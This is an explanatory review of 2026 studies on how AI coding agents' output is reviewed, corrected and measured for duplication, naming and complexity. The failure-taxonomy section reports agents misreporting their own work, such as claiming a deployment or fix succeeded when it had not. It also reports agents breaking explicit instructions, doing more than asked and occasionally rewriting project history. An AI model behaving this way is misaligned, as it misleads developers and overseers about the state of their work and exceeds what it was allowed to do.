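*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, with more code and fewer human review comments per line. Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agents' work was becoming more common across GitHub, but they counted even a single comment or approval as a review.

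Like the break-even sum, a count of merged pull requests leaves out reviewers' time. If each author saves an hour but a colleague spends an extra half hour on review, the team saves only half as much time as the author thinks. The study by He and colleagues did not measure reviewers' hours, so it is unknown how much extra review time would reduce the company's 46%.

### Why flat reverts say little about structure

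Although review became thinner, the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts stayed roughly flat, declining slightly. This is decent evidence that the company did not suddenly start shipping code that broke things, but it does not show whether the code had more duplication, poor names or needless complexity.

Developers revert a change when it visibly breaks something, usually soon after merging it. The duplicate tax calculation in `refund_total` gives the right answer at first, so nobody has a reason to revert it. When it eventually goes wrong, a developer repairs it with a new one-line pull request, which appears in the records as a bug fix. A confusing name or a needless layer of error checking doesn't even lead to a bug fix, but it slows down everyone who later reads the file.

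Reverts also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and fewer people at this company were reading the code. The share of pull requests that were reverted fell even though the number of reverts rose, because developers made 1.4 times as many reverts as before but 1.8 times as many pull requests.

He and colleagues looked for other signs of rework. Within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests busier developers more than faulty changes. This check missed fixes by other people and any made more than two weeks later. The company's records contained no measure of duplication or complexity.

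### Speed and complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

An earlier study from the same research group, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), did measure code structure. It compared 806 open-source GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not, using the same kind of before-and-after design. It dated adoption from the day a Cursor settings file first appeared in the project, and followed both groups until August 2025. The results therefore reflect models at least a year and a quarter older than those on sale in December 2026.

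In the first month after adopting AI, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits. In the second month, they made 15% more commits. After two months, the gains had disappeared.

The effects on the code lasted. Sonar's code checker, SonarQube, gave about 30% more warnings about possible bugs, security holes and maintenance problems. Cognitive complexity, a newer relative of McCabe's measure that is meant to reflect how hard code is for a person to follow, rose by about 42%. The share of duplicated lines rose by about 7%, which was not statistically significant. The checker usually counts only blocks of at least ten repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens, so it would miss a short copy like `refund_total` or one written differently.

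Some of this is due to having more code. In a second model that accounted for changes in each project's size and activity over time, adopting Cursor no longer had a clear effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by 9%. This suggests that the extra warnings came mainly from writing more code faster, and that the code written with Cursor was also somewhat harder to follow than its volume alone would explain.

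The second model also relates a project's complexity in one month to the number of lines added in the next, allowing for size, activity and Cursor adoption. Since a burst of work can itself raise complexity, the researchers predicted the current level from complexity two and three months earlier, so that a sudden change in the current month would not create a false link. Complex projects grew more slowly afterwards, which makes sense if developers and agents need longer to understand the code before they can change it.

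The size of the slowdown is less clear. The model's coefficient is −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a project's complexity multiplies the lines added in the next month by 2^−0.718, or about 0.61, a drop of 39%. He and colleagues give a drop of 64.5%. With a drop that large, one doubling would cancel the whole gain from Cursor, but they write elsewhere that cancelling it would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity, which fits the 39% figure much better.

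Either way, complexity can't be the main reason the speed gain disappeared. By the same calculation, a 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines added by about 22%, while in this model Cursor by itself multiplies them by about 2.8. The researchers think that many developers also got frustrated and stopped using the tool. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, and so were presumably still using it, projects kept some of the extra speed. Warnings and complexity also rose more in those projects.

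Lines added is an awkward measure of speed here, because a team that spends a month removing duplicate code will appear to have slowed down. Volunteers can drop a tool that annoys them, while the employees at the company with the doubling target had a quota, an unlimited budget and, later, better models. Their gains did not fade after two months, and nine months after adoption they were still producing about 1.4 times as many pull requests as they otherwise would have. Nobody measured whether their code was also becoming harder to change. That would do the most damage in the old Ruby core, which is also where AI had helped them least.

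## Records of corrections to generated code

Pull-request logs start when an author thinks the code is ready, so they omit any rework before that point. In 2026 several research groups studied more detailed records: conversations between programmers and assistants, commits in which people fixed generated code, and reviewers' comments on particular lines.

### How much of an agent's code people keep

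Entire is an open-source tool that saves a developer's conversations with a coding agent alongside the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of these conversations that developers chose to publish on GitHub. The first release, in April 2026, had almost 6,000 sessions from 205 projects. The September release has more than three times as many sessions, from 707 projects. All the sessions are from 2026, and most used Claude Code.

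The researchers measured how much of the agents' code people kept by replaying every edit, marking each line the agent had written, and checking which of those lines were in the developer's commit. They report *coding efficiency*, which divides the committed lines by all the lines the agent wrote, including any it later replaced, and *code survival rate*, which divides the committed lines by the agent's lines that were still there when it finished. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, and the developer deletes 30 and commits the other 70. The agent wrote 120 lines in total, so its coding efficiency is 70/120, or 58%, and its code survival rate is 70/100, or 70%.

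In the April release, coding efficiency was 44.3% and the survival rate was 50.3%. The paper's headline claim that 44% of agents' code survives therefore uses coding efficiency, the stricter measure. People deleted about 42% of what the agents wrote, and the agents replaced about 9%, usually because a user had told them to redo something. The researchers checked 100 of the deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

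In the September release, coding efficiency was 59.4%. Agents may have improved over the summer, but the sample also changed. It included new projects, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and people left more of the work to the agent. Sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which the researchers call vibe coding, rose from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in the latest months. People keep more of the agent's code in these sessions. In the April release, efficiency was 59.0% for vibe coding and 38.2% for sessions in which the person and the agent both wrote some of the code.

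The growth of vibe coding can't explain the whole increase. Even if every session had been vibe coding at April's rate, the overall figure would have been 59.0%, slightly below 59.4%. The September release also includes the earlier sessions, so if those contributed a third of the agents' code, efficiency in the newer sessions must have been about 67%. Better models are one possible reason, but the newcomers may also have had easier projects or read the code less carefully. Baumann and colleagues warn that the high survival of code in vibe coding could reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

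Neither rate measures the time people spend on rework. An agent can write 100 lines in seconds and a developer can delete them as quickly, so a low survival rate can involve little lost time. Vibe-coding sessions kept more of the agent's code but took a median of 12.6 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 4.8 minutes when the developer and the agent both wrote code. That comparison favours shared work, because it counts the lines people wrote themselves but not the time they spent writing them outside the session.

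### How often people push back

Baumann and colleagues also measured how often users object to what an agent has just done. An LLM sorted the users' messages into four groups. In a *correction*, the user supplies missing information or changes the approach, for example by pointing out a data field that the agent overlooked. In a *rejection*, the user undoes or refuses the work. In a *failure report*, the user tells the agent that the result doesn't work. In one session, an agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user sent a screenshot showing that it was still broken. The fourth group is everything else, such as new tasks and questions.

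In the April release, users pushed back after 39% of Claude Code's turns and interrupted it during another 5%. These rates stayed roughly level through September, even though people were keeping more of the code. In the September release, user interface work and debugging of version-control data had the highest pushback rate of any topic, at 74% each, although most prompts about version-control data came from Entire's own project.

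The agent was not necessarily wrong in all these cases, because the labelling instructions also count users who change their minds ("actually, let's do X instead") as pushing back. The LLM that labelled the messages also made mistakes. On 100 messages that people had labelled, it correctly decided whether the message was pushback 79% of the time, and chose the right group out of the four 67% of the time. Many turns also aren't attempts in the break-even sum, so the 39% pushback rate doesn't mean that q is about 0.6. In 19% of prompts, for example, users were asking about existing code or behaviour.

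### What went wrong in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) analyzes such complaints more strictly. It combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, another tool that saves conversations with agents. The 20,574 sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026, so the earliest predate most of today's agents.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 find episodes of misalignment, which they define as breakdowns between developer and agent that became visible when the developer objected. The same model then rechecked the episodes and discarded almost half because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The researchers then sorted the episodes into seven types, and an episode can belong to more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

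| What the agent did | All episodes | In code editors | On the command line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% | Turned a minimal change to one database column into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27% | 28% | 24% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% | Claimed that a deployment had succeeded when it hadn't |
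| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% | Broke features that had worked before |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | 13% | 9% | Blamed the cache for a build failure in particular files |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | 12% | 8% | Took a question as permission to change the code |
| Ran a command wrongly | 3% | 2% | 4% | Checked the wrong target |

The most common complaint was that the agent had ignored something the developer had told it, while ordinary bugs ranked fourth. The researchers attributed 74% of the cases of ignored instructions to the agent not following a clear instruction. When the agent misread a request, the most common cause was that the request was vague (44%). The researchers could not determine the cause in 27% of all episodes.

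In 90.5% of the episodes, the agent did not damage the project, and the developer lost only time and some trust in the agent. In 8.4%, it caused damage that was easy to reverse, most often to the code. Only 11 episodes led to damage that was hard to reverse, as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. These shares are approximate because GPT-5.4 matched the human judgment of severity in only 64% of test cases.

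The conversation showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.3%. Many of the others may well have ended happily, since users often move on without confirming that something works. In the resolved episodes:

- The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5%.
- The developer took over in 5.5%.
- The agent corrected itself in 3.0%.

The first figure is high partly because the researchers left out cases where an agent noticed its own mistake and fixed it before the developer objected. Self-correction was most common for wrongly run commands (20% of the resolved cases), where an error message usually reveals the problem at once. Developers most often took over when the agent had done more than they asked (13%), possibly because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to remove.

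The rate of problems fell by roughly 0.8 episodes per 100 user messages each month between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of that decline may come from people moving from editors, which had about 13 episodes per 100 messages, to the command line, which had about 5. In both settings, broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems, while the share of faulty code fell.

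The command-line figure of 5 per 100 is far below the 39% pushback rate in SWE-chat, even though many of the sessions are the same. Tang and colleagues counted each dispute once, however many messages it took, and required evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer said or meant. The measured correction rate therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as a correction.

### A catalogue of 87 faults

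Conversations with agents end before anyone has used the code for long. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, November 2026) combines three sources to include faults that people found later.

The researchers first searched public GitHub commits from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They read all 914 candidates and confirmed 230. Many of the others fixed problems that an AI had reported rather than caused, and some were duplicates or no longer available. The researchers also examined 299 ChatGPT conversations, linked to on GitHub, in which ChatGPT apologised or conceded a mistake. Of the 1,863 exchanges in these conversations, 453 contained a confirmed fault in the code. Finally, they interviewed 20 regular users of AI coding tools, of whom 17 were practitioners and three were researchers.

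The commits yielded 51 types of fault, the conversations another 25, and the interviews another 11. These 87 types fall into eight categories.

| Category | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 39% | Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically for no reason |
| Building and compiling | 25% | ChatGPT called a function that does not exist |
| Maintainability and readability | 12% | A class appeared twice in the same file |
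| Configuration | 6% | ChatGPT kept mishandling a library that a program needed |
| Performance | 4% | A styling tool scanned the whole project instead of one kind of file |
| Testing | 4% | A test expected the wrong result |
| User interface | 4% | A button or other element did not respond |
| Documentation | 4% | A comment was out of date |

Some faults are hard to spot by reading. When Copilot updated a security library to a new version, it also changed the checksum that an installer uses to verify the download. The new checksum looked valid but was wrong, so the installer would have rejected the correct file. Other faults undo earlier work. A developer asked ChatGPT to add a method to an F# program and then to extend the program to more types of data. When ChatGPT extended the program, it dropped the methods it had just added.

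### Why maintainability comes up more in interviews

Maintainability and readability account for only 11.8% of the instances, but 95% of the interviewees mentioned them. The interview figure includes anyone who mentioned the problem, even a programmer who had met it only once, and the interviewers asked specific questions based on the main categories. But confusing structure is also unlikely to appear in the other two sources, because it does not cause an error message to paste into a chat, and few people write commit messages blaming Copilot for awkward design.

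Half of the interviewees described duplicated code as a persistent problem, and the researchers found 26 instances across the three sources. In one conversation, the developer complained that ChatGPT had rebuilt a component called `PromptDescriptorViewer` inside another part of the program instead of reusing it. This is the same problem as in the invented `refund_total` example. Unclear or inconsistent names were rarer, with nine instances.

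Asking an AI assistant to restructure code can create new problems. In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT to fix a function that took too many inputs, and ChatGPT did so but produced a function that was too long.

All 20 interviewees said that AI tools save them time. Nine also mentioned the constant need to review and debug the results, which sometimes takes up much of the time saved. Sixteen said that the tools often leave out features they had asked for, and 16 had at some point abandoned a generated solution because they could not make it work. We don't know how often this happened. The researchers recruited the interviewees through personal contacts, so the numbers are not estimates for programmers in general.

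Tufano and colleagues could identify a cause for 186 of the faults. They attributed 116 to the model, most often because it lost track in a long conversation (28), invented parts of a library (27) or ignored instructions (24). They attributed the other 70 to the user's prompt: 43 to a missing requirement, 24 to an ambiguous request and three to a wrong one. All the interviewees admitted that their own prompts had caused some of their problems. A better model might not prevent the faults caused by prompts unless it asked about what was missing. In the April release of SWE-chat, Claude Code asked a question in only 1.4% of turns.

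### How a correction loop happens

Correction rounds waste the most time when they don't bring the code any closer to working. In one such conversation in the catalogue, a developer wanted ChatGPT to write code that would process text and restore the marks that show which part of a word is stressed. For illustration, the mark could be an apostrophe, as in "re'cord".

1. ChatGPT's code treated the mark as punctuation and separated it from the word, leaving three pieces: "re", the apostrophe and "cord".
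2. A later part of the code needed the whole word in order to put the mark back, so it failed.
3. When the result was wrong, ChatGPT changed how the code handled spaces, punctuation and the matching of words.
4. The first part of the code still split the word, so the later parts kept receiving broken pieces and the mark was still missing.

Each patch addressed a problem the developer could see in the output. Treating the mark as part of the word would have removed their cause, but it would have required changing a decision ChatGPT made at the start.

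A second developer used ChatGPT to write code that extracted information from pictures of receipts. The code relied on a regular expression, a pattern that describes what a line of text should look like. Whenever a receipt had a line in a new format, ChatGPT extended the pattern to cover it instead of designing a more general method. Some of these extensions made parts of the pattern optional but did not handle cases where those parts were missing, and the program began to crash. In a third conversation, ChatGPT used a function that did not exist. After the user complained, it offered several other faulty solutions and eventually returned to one with the original error.

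In a loop like these, q stays close to zero until somebody finds the underlying cause, however good the assistant is on average.

Tufano and colleagues found 54 instances of a fundamentally wrong method in the conversations and seven in the commits, so a study of commits alone would miss most of these cases. Developers probably notice that such code doesn't work and fix it or throw it away before committing.

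### Longer conversations in code review

Some corrections happen only after the code reaches a reviewer. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared 116,874 conversations in which people reviewed human-written code with 6,519 in which they reviewed agent-written code. The conversations come from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025, and each concerns a specific block of changed lines. Conversations about agent-written code were 11.8% longer.

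The difference is small in absolute terms. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about 1.97, or roughly one extra comment in every five conversations. The extra comments aren't necessarily more work for the reviewer, because the average includes the agent's replies. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, and said it couldn't create one only after the reviewer asked where it was.

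The extra discussion did not lead to more corrections either. After a person's first comments, 47.6% of the conversations about human-written code ended with a related change to the code, compared with 17.5% of those about agents' code. Many of the conversations about agents' code continued, but the rate of related changes fell as they went on. Reviewers asked why the code was written a certain way in 31% of first comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agents' code. They were nearly three times as likely to give an instruction without asking a question or explaining what was wrong when the code was an agent's.

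Part of reviewing an agent's pull request is therefore directing the agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) classified 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests as steering the agent. The 239 reviewers whom Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said that the effort of reviewing depends on whether somebody has explained and tested the change and remains available to answer for it.

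Slightly longer discussion of each change matters more when reviewers also have more changes to handle, as they did at the company with the doubling target.

### Silent fixes and other gaps

Developers often fix generated code without telling anyone. They rename a variable, delete an unnecessary check or rewrite a function, then commit the result under an ordinary message. Tang and colleagues miss these fixes because the developer never objects in the chat, and Tufano and colleagues miss them because the commit doesn't mention AI. The 230 commits that Tufano and colleagues confirmed come from almost four years of public activity on GitHub and are surely a tiny fraction of the real number.

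Fixes that developers make without telling the agent also distort the proportions. A developer can repair a small bug by hand faster than they can describe it, but is likely to complain when an agent ignores an instruction. Faulty code is therefore probably more common than its 18% share of episodes suggests. Poor names and mild duplication are probably undercounted too, because people tidy them up as they read.

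SWE-chat's survival figures reflect silent edits that developers make before committing, but not later changes. They also exclude sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work, because Entire saves a conversation only when it leads to a commit. The true share of agents' code that people keep is therefore probably lower than 59.4%.

Tufano and colleagues excluded conversations of more than 19 exchanges from their catalogue because these often mixed several tasks. When they later checked 30 of the long conversations that contained an apology, they found 128 faults, about 4.3 per conversation, compared with 1.5 in the conversations they had included. None of the faults was of a new type, so the check gave no reason to extend the list of 87. But the catalogue still omits the longest correction loops, which matters for estimating the amount of rework.

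*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded human participation in the review of 84% of agents' pull requests, but notes that maintainers may read code without leaving a comment. Zhong and colleagues had to rely on account names to tell who wrote the code, so code that a developer generates with an agent and submits personally counts as human-written. Their 11.8% therefore applies to pull requests that agents opened under their own names, and the comparison group probably includes a good deal of generated code.

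Nobody timed the corrections. Baumann and colleagues came closest by measuring how long sessions lasted, but they left out any period of more than two minutes in which the log showed no activity from the user or the agent. Their measure would therefore miss the time a developer spent reading an agent's code for ten minutes before replying.

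## Comparisons of generated and human-written code: duplication, names and complexity

Developers often repair generated code without telling anyone, so records of corrections miss many of its faults. Researchers can find some of these faults by comparing the code with code that people wrote. A program can measure millions of lines, but researchers first have to decide what counts as a duplicate or as needless complexity. That decision matters most for duplication, where two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

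### Copies in meaning and copies in text

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for Type-4 clones, which do the same job as existing code but are written differently. They studied 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python library for building AI agents. People had opened some of these and coding agents had opened the others. For each pull request, the researchers took the following steps:

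1. They listed every function the project contained before the change.
2. They used a model trained on code to turn each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for functions with similar jobs.
3. They compared each new function with every existing one, using a score that is near 0 for unrelated functions and 1 for identical ones.
4. They kept the highest score as the redundancy of the whole pull request, on the grounds that one bad duplicate is enough to cause trouble.

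They also left out functions that the author had only moved or renamed, since these would look like perfect copies.

The average score was 0.287 for agents, 1.87 times the 0.153 for people. The score measures resemblance, so 0.287 does not mean that 29% of the agents' code was duplicated. The two groups were similar at low scores and differed mainly between 0.3 and 0.8, a range that probably includes functions that are merely related. Both averages are oddly low for the closest match in an entire project, possibly because pull requests with no new functions scored zero. If so, agents would score higher simply by adding functions more often. The result covers a single project and agents from 2025 or earlier.

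Reviewers were nonetheless slightly less negative about the agents' work. The researchers ran an emotion classifier over people's review comments on 3,858 pull requests in popular Python projects. Most comments were neutral in both groups. Comments on human-written pull requests contained more anger, disgust, fear and surprise, while those on agents' pull requests contained more joy and sadness. Huang and colleagues suggest that because generated code looks right and usually passes its tests, reviewers check that it works but not whether the project already has a function that does the same thing.

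That would fit the skimming that practitioners described in the documents on code review. But the researchers measured tone, and a reviewer can politely ask for a duplicate to be removed. Reviewers may also see little point in getting angry with a program. Testing the explanation would require checking whether reviewers of the most redundant pull requests mentioned the existing function.

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found less repeated text in generated code than in human-written code. They searched GitHub for files from before 2026 with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They matched each one with code of similar length from the same project, written before the first commit that mentioned AI. Using a copy detector, they found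 that 14.3% of lines in the generated code were duplicated, compared with 27.6% in the human-written code. Nearly all of the difference came from copies in separate files.

Both studies may be right, because a text matcher misses most Type-4 clones. They also cover different ways of working. Most of Mao and colleagues' sample came from ChatGPT, and somebody who credits ChatGPT in a comment has probably pasted in one function and perhaps edited it, whereas an agent can open other files and copy from them. The human share of 27.6% is also well above Roy and Cordy's estimate for software in general, so the measured share depends heavily on how clones are counted.

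Mao and colleagues also found that developers had changed AI-assisted code more often than human-written code after 30 and 90 days, though the two differed little after 7 days. The extra changes were concentrated in a minority of cases. The researchers took this to mean that AI assistance creates maintenance work that appears later. However, their human-written code came from periods when the project's size was stable, and code from such periods probably needs fewer follow-up changes whoever wrote it.

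Agents can also leave duplicates much smaller than a function. For *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube on 206 Python projects before and after merging 1,210 bug fixes by agents, mostly OpenAI's Codex. Of the 1,059 new maintainability warnings, 212 were for repeated string literals, 157 for functions with high cognitive complexity, and 114 for unused function parameters. A string literal is text typed directly into the code. If a program spells out the status "overdue" in five places, anyone who changes the wording has to find all five.

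About 84% of the fixes introduced no issues, and a single Cursor pull request accounted for 233 of the 1,190 found. Duplicated lines stayed below 3% for every agent. The researchers had no human-written fixes to compare with, so we can't tell whether people would have left fewer repeated strings.

### GitClear's figures on copied and moved lines

The most widely quoted figures on duplication come from GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing code changes and so benefits if managers worry about code quality. GitClear sorts changed lines into types, including added, updated, deleted, copied and moved. Developers often move lines when they refactor, for example to put a repeated calculation into one shared function. If moved lines fell while copied lines rose, that would suggest that developers were reusing less code.

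GitClear's *AI Research Background*, which summarises its 2025 report on 211 million changed lines, says that moved lines fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025, while copied lines rose from 8% to 18%. However, LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, says that the report's data run only to 2024, and Voss, who blogs about software, puts copied lines at 12.3% that year. Copying rose by about half on Voss's figure and more than doubled on GitClear's.

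GitClear (2024) defines churn as the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. In the newest figures, from January 2026, heavy AI users produced 9 times as much churn as non-users, but also 4 to 10 times as much durable code. If both figures are right, the heavy users' ratio of churn to durable code was between 0.9 and 2.25 times that of non-users, so they may have reworked no more of their code than non-users did. GitClear says the productivity gap partly reflects who uses AI most.

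The figures from before 2026 all describe a trend over time and can't show that AI caused it. GitClear did not know which lines AI had written. It took each year's level of AI adoption from the Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys, according to LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), which reproduces the company's slides. Other changes in software companies after 2021 could have contributed to the trend.

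The shares can also mislead, because they depend on how much other code people write. Suppose that in 2021 a team moved 25 of the 100 lines it changed each day. If AI helps it change 250 lines a day and it still moves 25, the share falls from 25% to 10%, although the team refactors as much as before. That may be too little refactoring for the amount of new code, but it doesn't mean developers have given up on refactoring.

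The Cursor adoption study, which did have a comparison group, found no clear rise in duplicated lines. The rise in duplication that GitClear reported may be slowing. In 2026 its chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that it was encouraging that duplication "didn't increase as much" and that churn had risen only somewhat.

### Too few comments or too many

Duplicated code can be easy to read, so readability needs its own comparison. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (May 2026), Ye, Ran and colleagues compared human-written code with code from GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen 3.5, much newer models than those in most such studies. They gave each model 2,735 Python tasks that people had solved before 2022. Of these, 1,000 were functions from open-source projects and the rest were puzzles from LeetCode, a programming practice website.

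The researchers scored every solution with a model trained on 360 pieces of code that people had rated. The model's scores matched their ratings about three-quarters of the time. The results were nearly even, with the generated version scoring higher than the human one in 57% of comparisons on the open-source functions and 51% on the puzzles.

Two of the researchers then looked at what made code hard to read. They sampled 1,000 tasks and, for each, compared the human answer with the most readable of the five models' answers, then examined the less readable of the two. That was the human answer in 733 pairs and the generated one in 267. The paper reports far fewer faults than that many snippets should have produced, so rates calculated from its counts would be unreliable. The table instead gives each kind of fault as a share of all the faults in its group.

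| Fault | Human-written code (221 faults) | Generated code (144 faults) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little explanation in comments | 27% | 7% |
| Inconsistent style | 26% | 10% |
| Excess complexity | 19% | 33% |
| Poor structure | 11% | 11% |
| Poor names | 10% | 15% |
| Unexplained constants | 3% | 6% |
| Repeated code within the function | 3% | 1% |
| Comments that repeat the code | 1% | 17% |

Models put too much into their code, whereas people leave things out. The generated code also had faults that the researchers' original list didn't cover, such as several variables holding the same value, unexplained calls to outside libraries, and meaningless blank lines. These faults appeared in the best of five answers, a more favourable test than most programmers' experience. However, the snippets were single functions, so the low figure for repeated code doesn't measure whether models duplicate functions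 from elsewhere in the project.

The number of comments in generated code varies widely between models. In *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 11.9 lines of comments for 12.6 lines of code on easy puzzles, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote practically none. Both models date from 2025. Mao and colleagues also found more comments in generated code than in human-written code, but this may not hold for a particular assistant.

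### Few direct measurements of names

Programmers often complain about names, but very few researchers have measured them. Ye and colleagues found 22 poor names in human-written code and 21 in generated code. The two groups of code differed in size, so these similar counts don't show that people and models name things equally well.

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, a study of 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) made one of the few direct measurements of function name length. They took human-written functions from open-source projects and had three models write a new version of each from its description. The human-written names averaged 13.7 characters in Python and 13.8 in Java, while GPT-3.5's averaged 17.6 and 18.4.

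Only GPT-3.5's names are very useful as evidence, because the researchers gave the other models the function's first line, which already contains its name. Qwen's average name length of 13.8 in Python is therefore unsurprising. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the original ChatGPT in 2022, four years before the models now on sale. Length is also only a rough measure of a name's quality. `calculate_refund_total` is probably a better name than `total`, but "Component1", which Uddin complained about, is longer than `refund`.

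They also counted the distinct words and symbols that each author used across all the functions. The models' vocabularies were 85% to 88% as large as the human one, which suggests that their code is more repetitive but doesn't show whether the names are clear.

Automatic checkers can't detect whether a name describes a function well, because their naming rules are mostly about form. A rule that Python function names should be in lower case with underscores would accept `process_data_2`. To find out whether a name is misleading, somebody has to read the function, and preferably the code that calls it.

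### Complexity and what the measures miss

Generated code is often shorter and simpler than human-written code when models write single functions from a description. In Improta and colleagues' study, generated functions had about half as many lines as human-written ones, and their average cyclomatic complexity in Python was 2.5, compared with 4.0. Borg and colleagues' experiment found that the median AI-assisted solution was shorter than the median hand-written one.

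Improta and colleagues think the models left out things the human programmers had included, such as handling for errors and unusual cases. This is plausible, since a one-paragraph description rarely mentions everything a function does. The researchers also limited each answer to 512 tokens, which shortened the generated code by cutting off the longest functions. They did not run the functions to see whether they worked, so the comparison may include incomplete functions, which usually have lower complexity.

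An assistant can also make code needlessly complicated, as in this invented example. Both functions return the delivery charge for an order, which is $5 unless a member spends more than $50.

```python
# Over-engineered
def delivery_charge(order):
    # Check that the order exists
    if order is None:
        return 5
    # Check that the order has a total
    if order.total is None:
        return 5
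    # Check whether the order is large enough
    if order.total > 50:
        is_large = True
    else:
        is_large = False
    # Check whether the buyer is a member
    if order.is_member:
        is_member = True
    else:
        is_member = False
    # Return the delivery charge
    if is_large and is_member:
        return 0
    else:
        return 5

# Simple
def delivery_charge(order):
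    if order.total > 50 and order.is_member:
        return 0
    return 5
```

McCabe's complexity is the number of conditions plus one. The long version tests whether the order is missing, its total is missing, the total exceeds 50 and the buyer is a member, then tests the last two results again. Those six conditions give it a complexity of 7, compared with 3 for the simple version.

The functions give the same answer for every complete order. If the order or its total is missing, the simple one stops with an error, while the long one charges $5 without reporting an error. The extra checks can therefore hide a bug elsewhere in the program, which is what Ronacher complained about.

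Ye and colleagues give an example of an improvement that McCabe's complexity measure does not detect. A model wrote a function that classifies a number as positive, negative or zero and as even or odd. The user asked for a more readable version and got one with fewer comments and variables. Both versions have a complexity of 4, which is below McCabe's suggested limit of 10, so a checker set to that limit would accept either.

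The maintainability index is an attempt to do better by combining several measures. In the version that Improta and colleagues used, it is

100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) / 171

where V is a measure of how many symbols the code contains and how varied they are, C is the cyclomatic complexity and L is the number of lines. A higher score is better. Halving the number of lines while leaving everything else the same adds 16.2 × ln 2 × 100/171, or about 6.6 points. Cutting the complexity from 7 to 3, as in the example, adds only about half a point. The index is therefore mostly a measure of length. Improta and colleagues' generated functions scored 7 to 10 points higher than the human ones, and the researchers warn that this may only reflect their size.

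*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse when agents changed existing projects. Each of its 100 tasks pairs an old version of a real Python project with a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. One agent works out from the failing tests what is missing and writes at most five requirements, then a second agent changes the code. The cycle repeats up to 20 times. The researchers tested 20 models from eight companies and compared the successful results with the developers' own later version.

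Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the human code on Pylint, a style checker that checks things like line length and the form of names. All 20 scored worse on the maintainability index. The agents also changed fewer lines than the human developers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write tidy code with needlessly complex logic, while people use extra lines to split code into well-organised parts.

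Since the index mostly measures length, the result may mean that agents put new code into functions and files that were already long. That would match the company with the doubling target, where pull requests grew longer but did not touch more files. But the comparison was not quite fair to the agents, because they were told to make only the necessary changes and not go beyond the requirements, while the human developers were free to reorganise the project over several months. The win-and-loss counts also don't show how far behind the agents were. The finding is good evidence that agents don't clean up code when told to make small changes, but weaker evidence that they can't.

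### Whether duplication matters when agents maintain the code

Programmers avoid duplicating code largely because people change one copy and forget the others. An agent can search the whole project and update twenty copies of a tax rate almost as easily as one. Some programmers therefore argue that DRY ("don't repeat yourself") is a rule for human maintainers and will matter less as agents take over maintenance.

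The case for tolerating some clones long predates AI code generation. In a 2008 study of the Apache web server and the Gnumeric spreadsheet, Cory Kapser and Michael Godfrey judged that as many as 71% of the clones could be considered good for maintainability. For example, developers can test a risky change on a copy of part of the program without endangering the version that people rely on.

The same reasoning applies to agents, perhaps with more force. When an agent changes a function that thirty other functions call, it can break all thirty, whereas a change to a private copy affects only one caller. In SWE-CI, most models avoided breaking previously passing tests in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. A team whose agents often cause such failures might reasonably prefer a few duplicates to one shared function.

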